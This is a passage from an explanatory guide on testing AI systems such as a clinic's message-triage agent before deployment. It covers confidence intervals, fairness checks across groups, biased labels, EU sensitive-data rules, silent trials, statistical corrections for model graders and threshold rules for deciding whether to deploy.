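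The clinic can avoid these misreadings by deciding in advance how large a gap it could tolerate, say five points. If the whole interval lies within five points of zero, the clinic has ruled out an unacceptable gap, and if the whole interval lies beyond five points, it has found one. Any other result is unresolved, and the clinic should report it that way, with the number of urgent messages in each group.

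### Noora Health's results by language

Noora Health's test of its emergency triage system covered seven languages. Jagga and colleagues publish the rates for six of them, which imply these counts for the new version:

| Language | Emergencies caught | Recall | False alarms | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 37 of 45 | 82% | 21 of 82 | 26% |
| English | 24 of 31 | 77% | 8 of 45 | 18% |
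| Telugu | 20 of 23 | 87% | 18 of 59 | 31% |
| Marathi | 12 of 16 | 75% | 8 of 24 | 33% |
| Kannada | 10 of 13 | 77% | 8 of 27 | 30% |
| Punjabi | 8 of 11 | 73% | 8 of 29 | 28% |

Punjabi has the lowest recall, but catching one more emergency would have raised it to 82%, the same as Hindi. The published interval for Punjabi runs from 45% to 100%, although a system that has missed three emergencies can't have a true recall of 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 43% to 90%. Recall for Hindi could be anywhere from roughly 38 points higher than for Punjabi to 19 points lower.

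In their language table, Jagga and colleagues report no significant differences between two versions of the system within each language, but this doesn't show whether the system works equally well for Hindi and Punjabi speakers. They left out Odia, which had only eight emergencies. Subtracting the other languages from the total implies that the system caught all eight, but a system that misses 30% of Odia emergencies would still catch all eight about one time in 17.

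To detect a difference between 80% recall in one language and 70% in another, Noora Health would need about 290 emergencies in each. At the emergency rate in its test set, that means labelling more than 1,000 Punjabi messages, compared with the 40 it had. It plans to expand the dataset across languages. Until then, clinicians could reasonably check a larger share of the unflagged messages in the languages with the fewest test cases.

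### Changing only the stated group

A paired-identity test needs far fewer cases. The clinic takes a message and changes only the group the patient mentions, for example from "I'm a 58-year-old man" to "I'm a 58-year-old woman". If the detail is medically irrelevant, the agent should treat both versions the same way. The clinic can detect unequal treatment without knowing whether the message is urgent, though it needs a label to determine which version the agent got wrong.

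Suppose the clinic writes both versions of 300 urgent messages:

| | Woman's version flagged | Woman's version not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Man's version flagged | 230 | 18 |
| Man's version not flagged | 7 | 45 |

Recall is 82.7% for the men's versions and 79.0% for the women's. The agent treated 25 pairs differently, and 18 of those favoured the man. If sex made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Detecting the same 3.7-point gap with separate messages from real men and women would take about 1,800 urgent messages from each group.

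A single mismatched pair may reflect only the usual variation between runs, so the clinic should also run some messages twice, unchanged, to see how often the agent's two results differ.

Ramaswamy and colleagues used this design in their test of ChatGPT Health. On 14 vignettes that clearly called for an emergency visit or an appointment within 48 hours, the chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 19 of 112 responses about Black patients and 16 of 112 about other patients. After adjusting for differences between the vignettes, the odds of this error were 1.96 times as high for Black patients, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 7.53. The interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no difference between the groups, as well as with much lower or much higher odds for Black patients.

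The 224 responses contained so little information because 28 of the 35 errors came from the asthma scenario. ChatGPT Health got that scenario wrong nearly every time, whoever the patient was, and made no errors on most of the other vignettes. Changing the patient's race can reveal a difference only in cases where the system's answers vary. The same design did detect a larger effect in the borderline cases, where the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses when someone had played down the symptoms, compared with 8 of 240 when nobody had.

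Another difficulty is that the prompts described some patients as "Black" and left the race of the others unstated, so an effect might have come from mentioning race at all. A better test would compare messages that describe the patient as "Black", as "White", and with no mention of race.

Paired tests also miss much of what differs between real groups. Patients seldom mention their race to a clinic, but they write in different dialects, describe pain differently and make different spelling mistakes. An agent could pass every paired test and still misread messages from people who write in their second language. Changing the dialect as well would make the test more realistic, but a reviewer would then have to confirm that both versions still described the same symptoms. Changing some details also changes the right answer. Abdominal pain can mean something different in a patient who might be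 pregnant, so the clinic should leave such pairs out or label each version separately.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine, a choice caseworkers had made until then. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and by the city's own figures more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the results.

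The city took fairness seriously from the start. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, although it admitted that their labels were open to subjective interpretation. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates objected to the whole idea and in March 2022 asked the city to stop.

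Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model appears to have been harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but harder on Dutch applicants by the last. The figures also imply that it caught 59% of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating but only 44% of the Dutch ones. People concerned about harassment of migrants and people concerned about equal enforcement could both have cited this table in support.

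Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure was also easier to calculate, because the city only had to check the flagged applications. For the third, it would also have needed to know how many unflagged applications had nothing wrong with them.

In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications, and investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before automating a decision, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

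To correct the model, the city reweighted the past cases used to train it. Among applications that had been worth investigating, it gave less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. Among the rest, it did the reverse. The gap by nationality almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't checked for, grew. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's public register entry for Smart Check, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

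The city then tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix by raising the threshold for a flag, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

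Chance may have contributed to the gap between men and women in the pilot. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, the gap would have been 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.1. With higher rates of wrong flags, the same 22% relative difference would have been statistically significant. The city also appears to have tested its correction on the same applications that had revealed the bias, which would make them tuning data. A fresh set of past applications might have exposed the problem before the pilot.

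Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. In November 2023 the city official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project instead. It had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

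Stopping was defensible because the model had failed at its main job as well as on fairness. The case is weaker evidence that nobody can build a fair model for this purpose. Lighthouse Reports argues that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another when groups differ in how often they make errors. Equality on every measure at once is mathematically impossible in that situation, but a more accurate model can still narrow several gaps together.

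Any correction needs to be tested, because a method that improves one measure may worsen another. Roy and colleagues tried two corrections on their invented patients. Setting a separate threshold for each insurance group reduced the gap in error rates in all 48 runs, from an average of 51 points to 22. Adjusting the predicted probabilities for each group made them more accurate overall, but widened the gap in error rates in 28 of the 48 runs. Separate thresholds also require the system to know each patient's group when it makes a decision, which raises legal and ethical questions.

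### When the labels are biased

More data would not have helped if Smart Check's labels were biased. The best-known example of biased labels is a health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. Roy and colleagues write that the algorithm was meant to identify patients who needed extra care, but it used health costs as a measure of need. It gave Black patients lower scores than White patients who were just as ill, because less money had been spent on their care. The problem was not visible in the algorithm's overall performance figures.

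Using health costs as a proxy label for need can make an unfair system look perfect. Suppose two groups each contain 100 patients who need extra care. In group A, 80 of them have high costs, but in group B only 50 do, because its members find it harder to get appointments. If a system flags every high-cost patient and no one else, its recall is 100% in both groups when the labels record cost. Measured against real need, its recall is 80% in group A and 50% in group B. Adding more patients with the same kind of label would not reveal this gap.

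The clinic would make the same mistake if it labelled a message urgent whenever staff had called the patient back within an hour. If staff respond more slowly to messages in poor English, the labels will understate how urgent those messages are, and an agent that does the same will score well. Nurses should label messages by the symptoms described. Their judgements may also be biased, so the clinic could give them pairs of messages that differ only in the patient's stated group and check whether their labels differ.

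### Missing group data and EU rules

Many organisations never record the characteristics needed to check fairness across groups. Leaving a characteristic out of the system doesn't make the system fair, because other facts about a person often correlate with it, as with nationality in Smart Check. Leaving it out also prevents the organisation from measuring the gap between groups.

The clinic can ask patients for their ethnicity or first language, explaining why it is asking and that answering is voluntary. It should report results for patients who don't answer as a separate group, because they may differ from those who do. Guessing the group from a name or postcode is less reliable and tends to shrink the measured gap. If recall is 80% in one group and 60% in another of equal size, and the guess is wrong for 20% of each, the clinic will measure 76% and 64%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20.

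Data protection law has been another obstacle. The EU restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation. Its AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data to find and correct bias, but according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the permission covered only them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, widened it. Under *Article 4a* of the Act, the permission now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models.

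The wider permission applies only to biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
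- Only authorised people can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data.

In January, EU data protection authorities asked for the permission to remain narrow and well protected, according to the National Law Review. The provision does not require organisations to look for bias, so those that prefer not to know can still avoid checking under it.

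Because of the ban on sharing, the clinic can't send patients' ethnicity to the agent's supplier and ask for a fairness report. It would have to run the comparison itself. Amsterdam did something similar when it ran Lighthouse Reports' tests on its own data and gave the journalists only the totals for each group. The duty to delete may also prevent the clinic from keeping a permanent test set that includes ethnicity, so it might have to ask patients again before it tests a later version of the agent. Age and sex are not on the EU's list of sensitive categories, so the clinic can start with those under the ordinary data protection rules.

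## What to do when no test set exists

Many organisations that want to deploy an AI system have no labelled cases. What they should do depends on why the labels are missing:

- Nobody has made them yet, although competent people could. A nurse can read an old message and decide whether it was urgent.
- The truth arrives late or costs a lot to establish. A hospital may wait three years to learn whether a cancer has returned, and a pharmacist may need an hour to check a long reply about drug interactions.
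- People don't agree on what the truth would be. If five patients want the last appointment of the day, doctors may disagree about who should get it even when they know everything about all five.

One system can have all three problems. The clinic's staff could label the agent's urgent flags this week, but they would need a pharmacist to grade its replies about medicines, and they may never agree on who should get the last appointment.

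### When nobody has made the labels yet

The clinic can build its test set in four stages:

| Stage | Cases | What the clinic learns |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 50 real messages | Whether two nurses agree, and whether the agent has gross faults |
| Random sample | 300 messages | Accuracy to within about 3 points, if it is near 90% |
| Added emergencies | 100, found without the agent's help | Recall to within about 7 points, if it is near 85% |
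| Silent trial | Several weeks of live messages | Whether those scores hold in daily use |

Two nurses label every message in the first three stages, following the labelling protocol described earlier. At a minute per message, that takes each of them seven and a half hours, plus the time to find the emergencies and settle disputes. A team that thinks its task is too subjective to test should run the pilot before giving up, because two people often agree more than they expected when they follow written guidelines.

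The pilot can show that an agent is unsuitable, but not that it is ready to deploy. If the agent is right on 40 of the 50 messages, its true accuracy is probably between 67% and 89%, so it is unsuitable for a job that requires 95%. But even if it were right on all 50, its true accuracy could be as low as 93%.

### How a silent trial works

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the system processes live cases while the people making the decisions can't see its output. The clinic could run one like this:

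1. The agent reads each message as it arrives and stores its decision where the nurses can't see it.
2. The nurses handle the message as usual, and the clinic records what they did and when.
3. Later, other nurses label every message that either the agent or the staff treated as urgent, plus a random sample of the rest. They don't see who flagged what.
4. The clinic compares both the agent and its own staff with these labels.

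The last step also measures the error rate of the clinic's current practice, which the clinic may never have known. If the clinic receives 200 messages a day and 2% are urgent, it will take about 25 days to collect 100 urgent ones.

The main advantage of a silent trial over a test on old data is that it uses the cases the system would really handle. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that live data include the true mix of cases, differences in how staff collect the data, and features of the workflow that older datasets may miss. A silent trial can also reveal practical problems. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends measuring how often the system raises an alert, along with its recall, precision and performance in subgroups. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, on AI in women's reproductive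 health, also recommends checking whether the data the system needs are available in time.

The clinic should decide beforehand what to do if the hidden agent flags an emergency that the staff have missed. For example, a nurse with no other part in the trial could check the agent's flags several times a day and step in if a patient is in danger.

A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the output. They may ignore correct flags or trust wrong ones, and *Generating Real‐World Evidence* warns that close agreement between a system and its users may reflect overreliance. Whether patients do better with the system is a separate question, ideally answered with a randomised trial.

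An international review of silent trials in hospitals found no formal guidelines and huge variation in methods and measures, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Some trials used measures that weren't clinically useful, and others reported no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a separate review, also found that methods vary and nobody has standardised them. The CANAIRI project, which made the case for local testing in *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), is now preparing guidance. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory for hospitals that adopt AI tools.

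### A silent trial that found a serious fault

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how a model failed at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto before it could affect any patient. The model used ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which of them had an obstruction that would need surgery. It was meant to reduce the number of invasive tests and speed up surgery for the infants who needed it.

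From August to December 2020, the clinical team treated patients as usual while separate researchers ran the model on the same ultrasound images. The researchers later recorded which children had surgery and used that as the label. Hiding the predictions from the surgeons protected the labels as well as the patients, because the predictions could have influenced who had surgery.

The table includes the AUROC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing at random.

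| Test | AUROC | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, after converting the images | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, with a retrained model | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged all 523 kidney images. Its recall was therefore perfect, and a report that gave only recall would have made the model look better than before. But anyone could tell without labels that the model wasn't working, because it flagged every image.

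The main cause of the drop in performance was the file format. The original images were JPEG files, while the trial included PNG files, and saving the new images as JPEGs restored most of the performance. The team had suspected a change in the patients, since the infants in the trial were younger and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, but giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The random fifth of the original data couldn't reveal the format problem because it came from the same files as the training data.

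The researchers used the first trial to find and repair the fault, so the cases in that trial became tuning data. They added those cases to the training set and ran a second silent trial on new ones. This is the right procedure, but it doubles the work.

The second result is less precise than it looks because the 75 obstructed cases came from only 28 children, many of whom had several scans. Kwong and colleagues also report recall above 90% in every subgroup and take this as support for the model's safety, but only six of the obstructed cases were in girls and only one was in a child with swelling in both kidneys.

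### When the truth arrives late

Sometimes the clinic can build a test set just by storing the system's predictions and waiting for the outcomes. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent deployment at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. A model predicted how long each of 1,052 admissions would last, and the researchers compared the stored predictions with the actual stays, which were known at discharge and required no extra labelling.

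Waiting is less practical if the outcome takes years. A hospital can test the system on old cases whose outcomes it already knows, then run a short silent trial to check that the data the system receives today still resemble the data from those cases. The Toronto team would have caught its file-format problem this way within days, since the problem was visible from the flags alone.

If labels are expensive rather than late, the organisation has to learn as much as it can from a few of them.

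### Sampling the cases that the system didn't flag

Suppose the agent reads 10,000 messages and flags 600, and nurses confirm that 420 of those are emergencies. Precision is 70%, but recall depends on the other 9,400 messages. The nurses read a random 500 of them and find four emergencies. If the same share of all the unflagged messages are emergencies, the agent missed about 75:

missed emergencies = 9,400 × 4/500 = 75

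recall = 420 / (420 + 75) = 85%

The nurses read 1,100 messages instead of 10,000, but the estimate is rough. Finding four emergencies in 500 messages is compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 2%. The agent may therefore have missed from 20 to 191 emergencies, which puts its recall between about 69% and 95%. If the nurses read 2,000 unflagged messages and found 16 emergencies, the range for recall would narrow to about 78% to 91%.

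Each emergency in the sample of 500 represents about 19 in the inbox. If the nurses overlooked a fifth emergency in the sample, the estimate of recall would be about 3 points too high. Two nurses should therefore read every sampled message, mixed with flagged ones so that they can't tell which messages were flagged.

Concentrating on the messages most likely to contain a missed emergency can make the estimate of recall worse. Suppose 1,400 of the unflagged messages mention a symptom and 8,000 don't. The nurses read 400 from the first group and find 20 emergencies, which implies 70 in the whole group. They read 100 from the second group and find none. By the rule of three, up to 3% of the second group could be emergencies, or 240 messages. Even if the figure of 70 were exact, recall could be as low as 58%. A targeted search helps find examples of the agent's mistakes, but estimating recall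 also requires a large sample from the large, apparently safe group.

### Correcting a grader's score for its errors

Free-text replies pose a different problem, because every reply needs a judgement. The clinic might ask a model to grade thousands of replies and ask nurses to check a few hundred. Suppose the grader passes 90% of 5,000 replies. The nurses then judge another 400, drawn at random from the same traffic:

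| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses judge right (345) | 338 | 7 |
| Nurses judge wrong (55) | 22 | 33 |

The grader passes 98% of the right replies and 40% of the wrong ones, so some of its passes are undeserved. A formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct the results of imperfect medical tests gives the true accuracy:

true accuracy = (share passed − pass rate for wrong replies) / (pass rate for right replies − pass rate for wrong replies)

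= (0.90 − 0.40) / (0.98 − 0.40) = 86%

This grader overstates the score of any agent whose true accuracy is below about 95%, because such agents give it enough wrong replies to pass by mistake.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply this formula to model graders and add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the grader's error rates. They simulated 10,000 tests at each of 21 levels of true accuracy, with 1,000 graded answers and 200 human labels per test. The corrected intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, as they should. Intervals based on the grader's raw scores almost never did, except at a few levels where the grader's errors cancelled out.

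The correction isn't always worth making. In the clinic's example, the corrected score has a margin of error of 4.1 points. The 400 human labels alone give the same accuracy estimate with a margin of 3.4 points, so the clinic would have done better to ignore the grader. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a grader is equally reliable on right and wrong answers, it has to be right at least 85% of the time to help when the agent's accuracy is 50%, and about 93% of the time when the agent's accuracy is 90%.

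On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, none of the seven model graders tested was reliable enough to beat human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

### When the grader's error rates change

The formula also fails if the grader's error rates were measured on different replies. Suppose the clinic releases a new version of its agent with the same true accuracy of 86%, but its wrong replies are more convincing and the grader passes 50% of them. The grader's raw score rises to 91.4%. If the clinic reuses the old error rates, the corrected accuracy will be 88.6%, so the agent will appear to have improved by more than two points when its accuracy hasn't changed.

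Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that such a mistake can reverse a comparison. The formula divides by the grader's pass rate for right answers minus its pass rate for wrong ones. This difference is 0.58 for the clinic's grader and 0 for a grader that can't tell right from wrong. The weaker the grader, the smaller the difference and the more the formula magnifies any mismatch.

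In a test on biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on answers from the model Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3, which means it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. When Fiedler reused one model's error rates for both models in this subject, the corrected results could show the wrong model as better with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's error rates separately for each model. This removes much of the saving from reuse, at least until somebody has shown that the rates are stable.

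*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the grader's error rates into the estimate and lets them differ between types of output. The clinic could use separate rates for short and long replies, but each type would need its own human labels.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a method that usually makes better use of the same labels. It takes the grader's score on the unlabelled cases and subtracts the amount by which the grader was too generous on the labelled ones:

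estimate = P − (p − y)

Here P is the share of unlabelled replies that the grader passes, p is the share of labelled replies that it passes, and y is the share of labelled replies that people judge right. In the clinic's example, the grader passes 90% of both sets and the nurses judge 86.25% of the labelled set right, so the estimate is 90 − (90 − 86.25), or 86.25%. If the grader had passed 91% of the unlabelled replies, the estimate would have been one point higher, because the difference would suggest that the 400 labelled replies were slightly worse than the rest.

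With n labelled and N unlabelled replies, the margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(V₁/n + V₂/N)

V₁ is the variance of the difference between the grader's verdict and the human label, counting a pass or a right answer as 1 and anything else as 0. V₂ is the variance of the grader's verdicts. V₁ is small because the grader's verdict differed from the nurses' label on only 29 of the 400 replies. V₂ matters little because the grader can easily assess thousands of replies.

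If the grader is poor, this interval can be wider than the one from human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes the problem by giving the grader less weight when its verdicts are less informative. The table compares all the methods on the clinic's data:

| Method | Estimated accuracy | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's raw score | 90% | 0.8 points |
| 400 human labels alone | 86% | 3.4 points |
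| Grader's score corrected for its error rates | 86% | 4.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 86% | 2.7 points |
| *PPI++* | 86% | 2.6 points |

The raw score has the narrowest margin but is the only wrong answer. The correction for error rates does worse than prediction-powered inference because it uses the labels only to estimate how often the grader errs, and doesn't use the fact that 345 of the 400 replies were right.

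That omission becomes an advantage if the labelled replies aren't typical. Suppose the clinic had taken its labelled replies from a difficult month in which only 75% were right. The grader, with the same error rates, would have passed 83.5% of them, overstating their accuracy by 8.5 points. Prediction-powered inference would have put the agent's current accuracy at 81.5%, almost 5 points too low, while the older formula would still have given 86%. Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula for this reason. A clinic that can label a random sample of its current replies avoids the problem and should use *PPI++*.

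### How many labels a model grader can save

The clinic's 400 labels are worth about 680 when it combines them with the grader's verdicts through *PPI++*. Having the grader judge more replies wouldn't add much, because even an unlimited number would only raise that figure to about 720.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method that combines a random sample of labels with right-or-wrong verdicts can do better. The largest possible gain depends on the correlation, ρ, between the grader's verdicts and the truth:

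largest gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

If the grader agrees with the truth no more often than the tested model is right, ρ² is at most 0.5 and the gain is at most 2, so the grader can save at most half the human labels, however many replies it grades. Such a grader adds little because it is no more accurate than a rule that passes every reply. If an agent is right 90% of the time, for example, that rule agrees with the truth 90% of the time.

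This limit matters most for the newest and strongest models, which may be better than any available grader. In practice, savings were usually less than half. On two public tests, MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found a gain above 2 only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the grader output a probability instead of a pass or fail helped somewhat, but the gain stayed below 2 when the tested model was stronger than the grader.

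Larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, a grader may be able to verify that a booking matches a patient's request even if it couldn't have handled the whole conversation. Specialised graders can also do better when there is plenty of training data.

High agreement with people is a poor guide to whether a grader is safe to use. Dorner and colleagues show that a grader that is right 85% of the time can still give a model a score that is off by up to 15 points in either direction. It could therefore rank two models in the wrong order even if their true scores were almost 30 points apart.

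*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) finds the same danger in significance tests that treat a grader's scores as human labels. In one demonstration, a grader that had "substantial agreement" with people produced a difference that looked highly significant but didn't exist. For many measures of agreement on numerical scales, the risk of such false findings was greatest when agreement was almost perfect. Arawjo's software applies prediction-powered corrections to the usual tests and doesn't report results with fewer than 15 human labels. Its rule of thumb is that a grader is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4, and too poor to use below 0.2. The clinic's grader, with a ρ² of 0.44, only just qualifies.

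### When nobody agrees on the right answer

None of these methods can help the clinic test how its agent chooses who gets the last appointment of the day, because doctors can't agree on the labels. The clinic can still check whether the agent's choices depend on things that everybody agrees shouldn't matter:

| Change to the five requests | What should happen |
|---|---|
| None: run them again | The agent chooses the same patient |
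| List them in a different order | The agent chooses the same patient |
| Correct one patient's spelling | The agent chooses the same patient |
| Add that one patient's pain is getting worse | That patient is no less likely to be chosen |

The first row is a consistency test and the next two are invariance tests. The last row is a directional test, which requires people to agree only on which way a change should move the decision.

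Suppose the clinic collects 200 groups of five requests, and the agent chooses a different patient in 30 groups when the order is reversed. That is a fault no matter which patients deserved the appointments. If each group has one right answer, at least one of the two choices in each of those 30 groups was wrong, so the agent made at least 30 errors in 400 choices. Nobody can say how many more it made. Many doctors would object to an agent that always chose the oldest patient, yet it would pass all the tests in the table.

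A model can also be consistent but wrong where a right answer exists. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 was the most consistent of three models when the researchers repeated their questions, but it still made major safety errors.

Model graders need consistency tests too. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) studied graders that compare two items. On 43% of the pairs, the grader's probabilities implied that it would give its less likely verdict at least a fifth of the time. A team that runs such a grader only once on each pair may not notice how uncertain the verdict is.

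### Narrowing the task or leaving the decision to a person

If the clinic can't test a decision, it can give the agent a smaller job that it can test. The agent could offer patients the next free appointment, which the clinic can check against the booking system, and leave the last appointment of the day to the receptionist. The clinic would then need to test whether the agent recognises requests outside its job.

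The agent can also prepare a decision without making it. For the last appointment, it could list each patient's symptoms and waiting time. It shouldn't rank the patients, because people tend to accept suggestions, as the annotators who saw GPT-4's labels did. The receptionist's choice may be no more correct than the agent's, but the receptionist can explain it and a patient can ask a doctor to reconsider.

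Human review protects patients only if the reviewer sees the cases where the system could fail. Nurses who review only the messages an AI agent flags as urgent will catch false alarms but not missed emergencies. To catch those, they would also have to read the unflagged messages, which would take up most of the time the agent was meant to save.

*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends a pilot between a successful silent trial and full deployment. A person explicitly approves the system's actions, the system has limited privileges, and staff have tested what they will do if it fails. To test this, the clinic could switch off its agent for a morning and check that every message still reaches a nurse. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* also recommends suspending a system whenever the data it needs are missing or its performance falls outside limits set in advance.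 For a decision without labels, the clinic could set those limits only on what it can observe, such as the number of flags or the results of repeated consistency tests.

The last option is not to deploy and to keep the clinic's present process, whose error rate may also be unknown. If labels are merely missing, the clinic can meanwhile run a silent trial to learn how often the agent and its own staff are wrong. But waiting won't help if doctors can't agree on the right answer, and the clinic would first have to settle what it wants the decision to achieve.

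## Turning test results into a decision to deploy

If the clinic's managers see the test scores before they agree on what counts as good enough to switch the agent on, the scores will influence the standard. A recall of 92% sounds high to a manager who has already paid for the agent, while a nurse may notice that it misses eight of every hundred emergencies.

The clinic can avoid this by agreeing on a rule before the test:

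1. Write down a threshold for each measurement and the reason for it.
2. After the test, compare each threshold with the unfavourable end of the 95% confidence interval. For recall that is the lower end, and for an error rate it is the upper end.
3. If the whole interval meets the threshold, the agent passes. If the whole interval falls short, the agent fails. If the threshold lies inside the interval, the result is unresolved.
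4. Where errors could do serious harm, treat an unresolved or unmeasured item as not passed.

The clinic's results might look like this:

| Measurement | Threshold | Result | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | At least 85% | 276 of 300 (92%) | 88% to 95% | Passed |
| Forbidden requests fulfilled | At most 5% | 2 of 150 (1.3%) | 0.4% to 4.7% | Passed |
| Red-flag recall | At least 90% | 92 of 100 (92%) | 85% to 96% | Unresolved |
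| Recall gap by first language | At most 5 points | No record of language | None | Unmeasured |

The agent's measured recall of 92% is above the 90% threshold, but its true recall could be as low as 85%. It would have passed if it had caught 96 of the 100 emergencies. If it kept catching 92%, the clinic would need to test it on about 870 emergencies to show that its recall was above 90%.

This rule often rejects good agents. With 100 emergencies, an agent whose true recall is exactly 90% has a 2% chance of passing, which is what the clinic wants, but an agent with a true recall of 95% has only a 44% chance. Testing on 300 emergencies would raise that chance to about 88%. Lowering the threshold after seeing the result, however, would bring back the problem the rule was meant to solve.

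The fairness result will take longer. Even if recall were 92% in both language groups, the clinic would need about 230 emergencies from each to rule out a gap of more than five percentage points.

Based on these results, the agent isn't ready to decide which messages a nurse reads. It could still sort prescription requests if nurses keep reading every message, because they would still read any emergency message it failed to flag.

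### When nobody has measured the present process

There are serious objections to the last step of the rule, which counts missing evidence against the agent. One is that the nurses who read the inbox today have never taken this test either. If the clinic has trusted them for years without knowing their recall, it seems unfair to require a recall figure for the agent.

Suppose the clinic gives the same 100 emergencies to its nurses, working at their normal speed:

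| | Nurses caught it | Nurses missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent caught it | 74 | 18 |
| Agent missed it | 4 | 4 |

The nurses caught 78 and the agent caught 92. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 5 to 23 points, so the agent is clearly better at this task. A clinic that rejected it for falling short of 90% would leave its patients with the worse reader. The objection is therefore right that thresholds should take account of how well the present process works. Amsterdam, for example, tested its caseworkers as well as its welfare model.

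But the clinic had to measure both error rates to learn that the agent is better. If it had measured neither, the nurses' unknown error rate would not be evidence in the agent's favour. Staff also have some indirect evidence for an established process, such as the patient outcomes they have seen over the years. And different nurses tend to make different mistakes, whereas a single fault in an agent can affect every similar patient. ChatGPT Health, for example, repeatedly misjudged the same asthma attack.

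The table also shows that if the nurses keep reading every message and the agent reads them too, together they catch 96 of the 100. Using the agent as a second check requires less proof than replacing the nurses' check with it, provided that the nurses don't read less carefully because they know the agent is there.

### The cost of waiting

Delaying deployment can also harm patients. If the agent is better, then while the clinic labels its test cases, it misses 14 more of every hundred emergencies than it would with the agent. Managers may give these misses too little weight because they seem normal.

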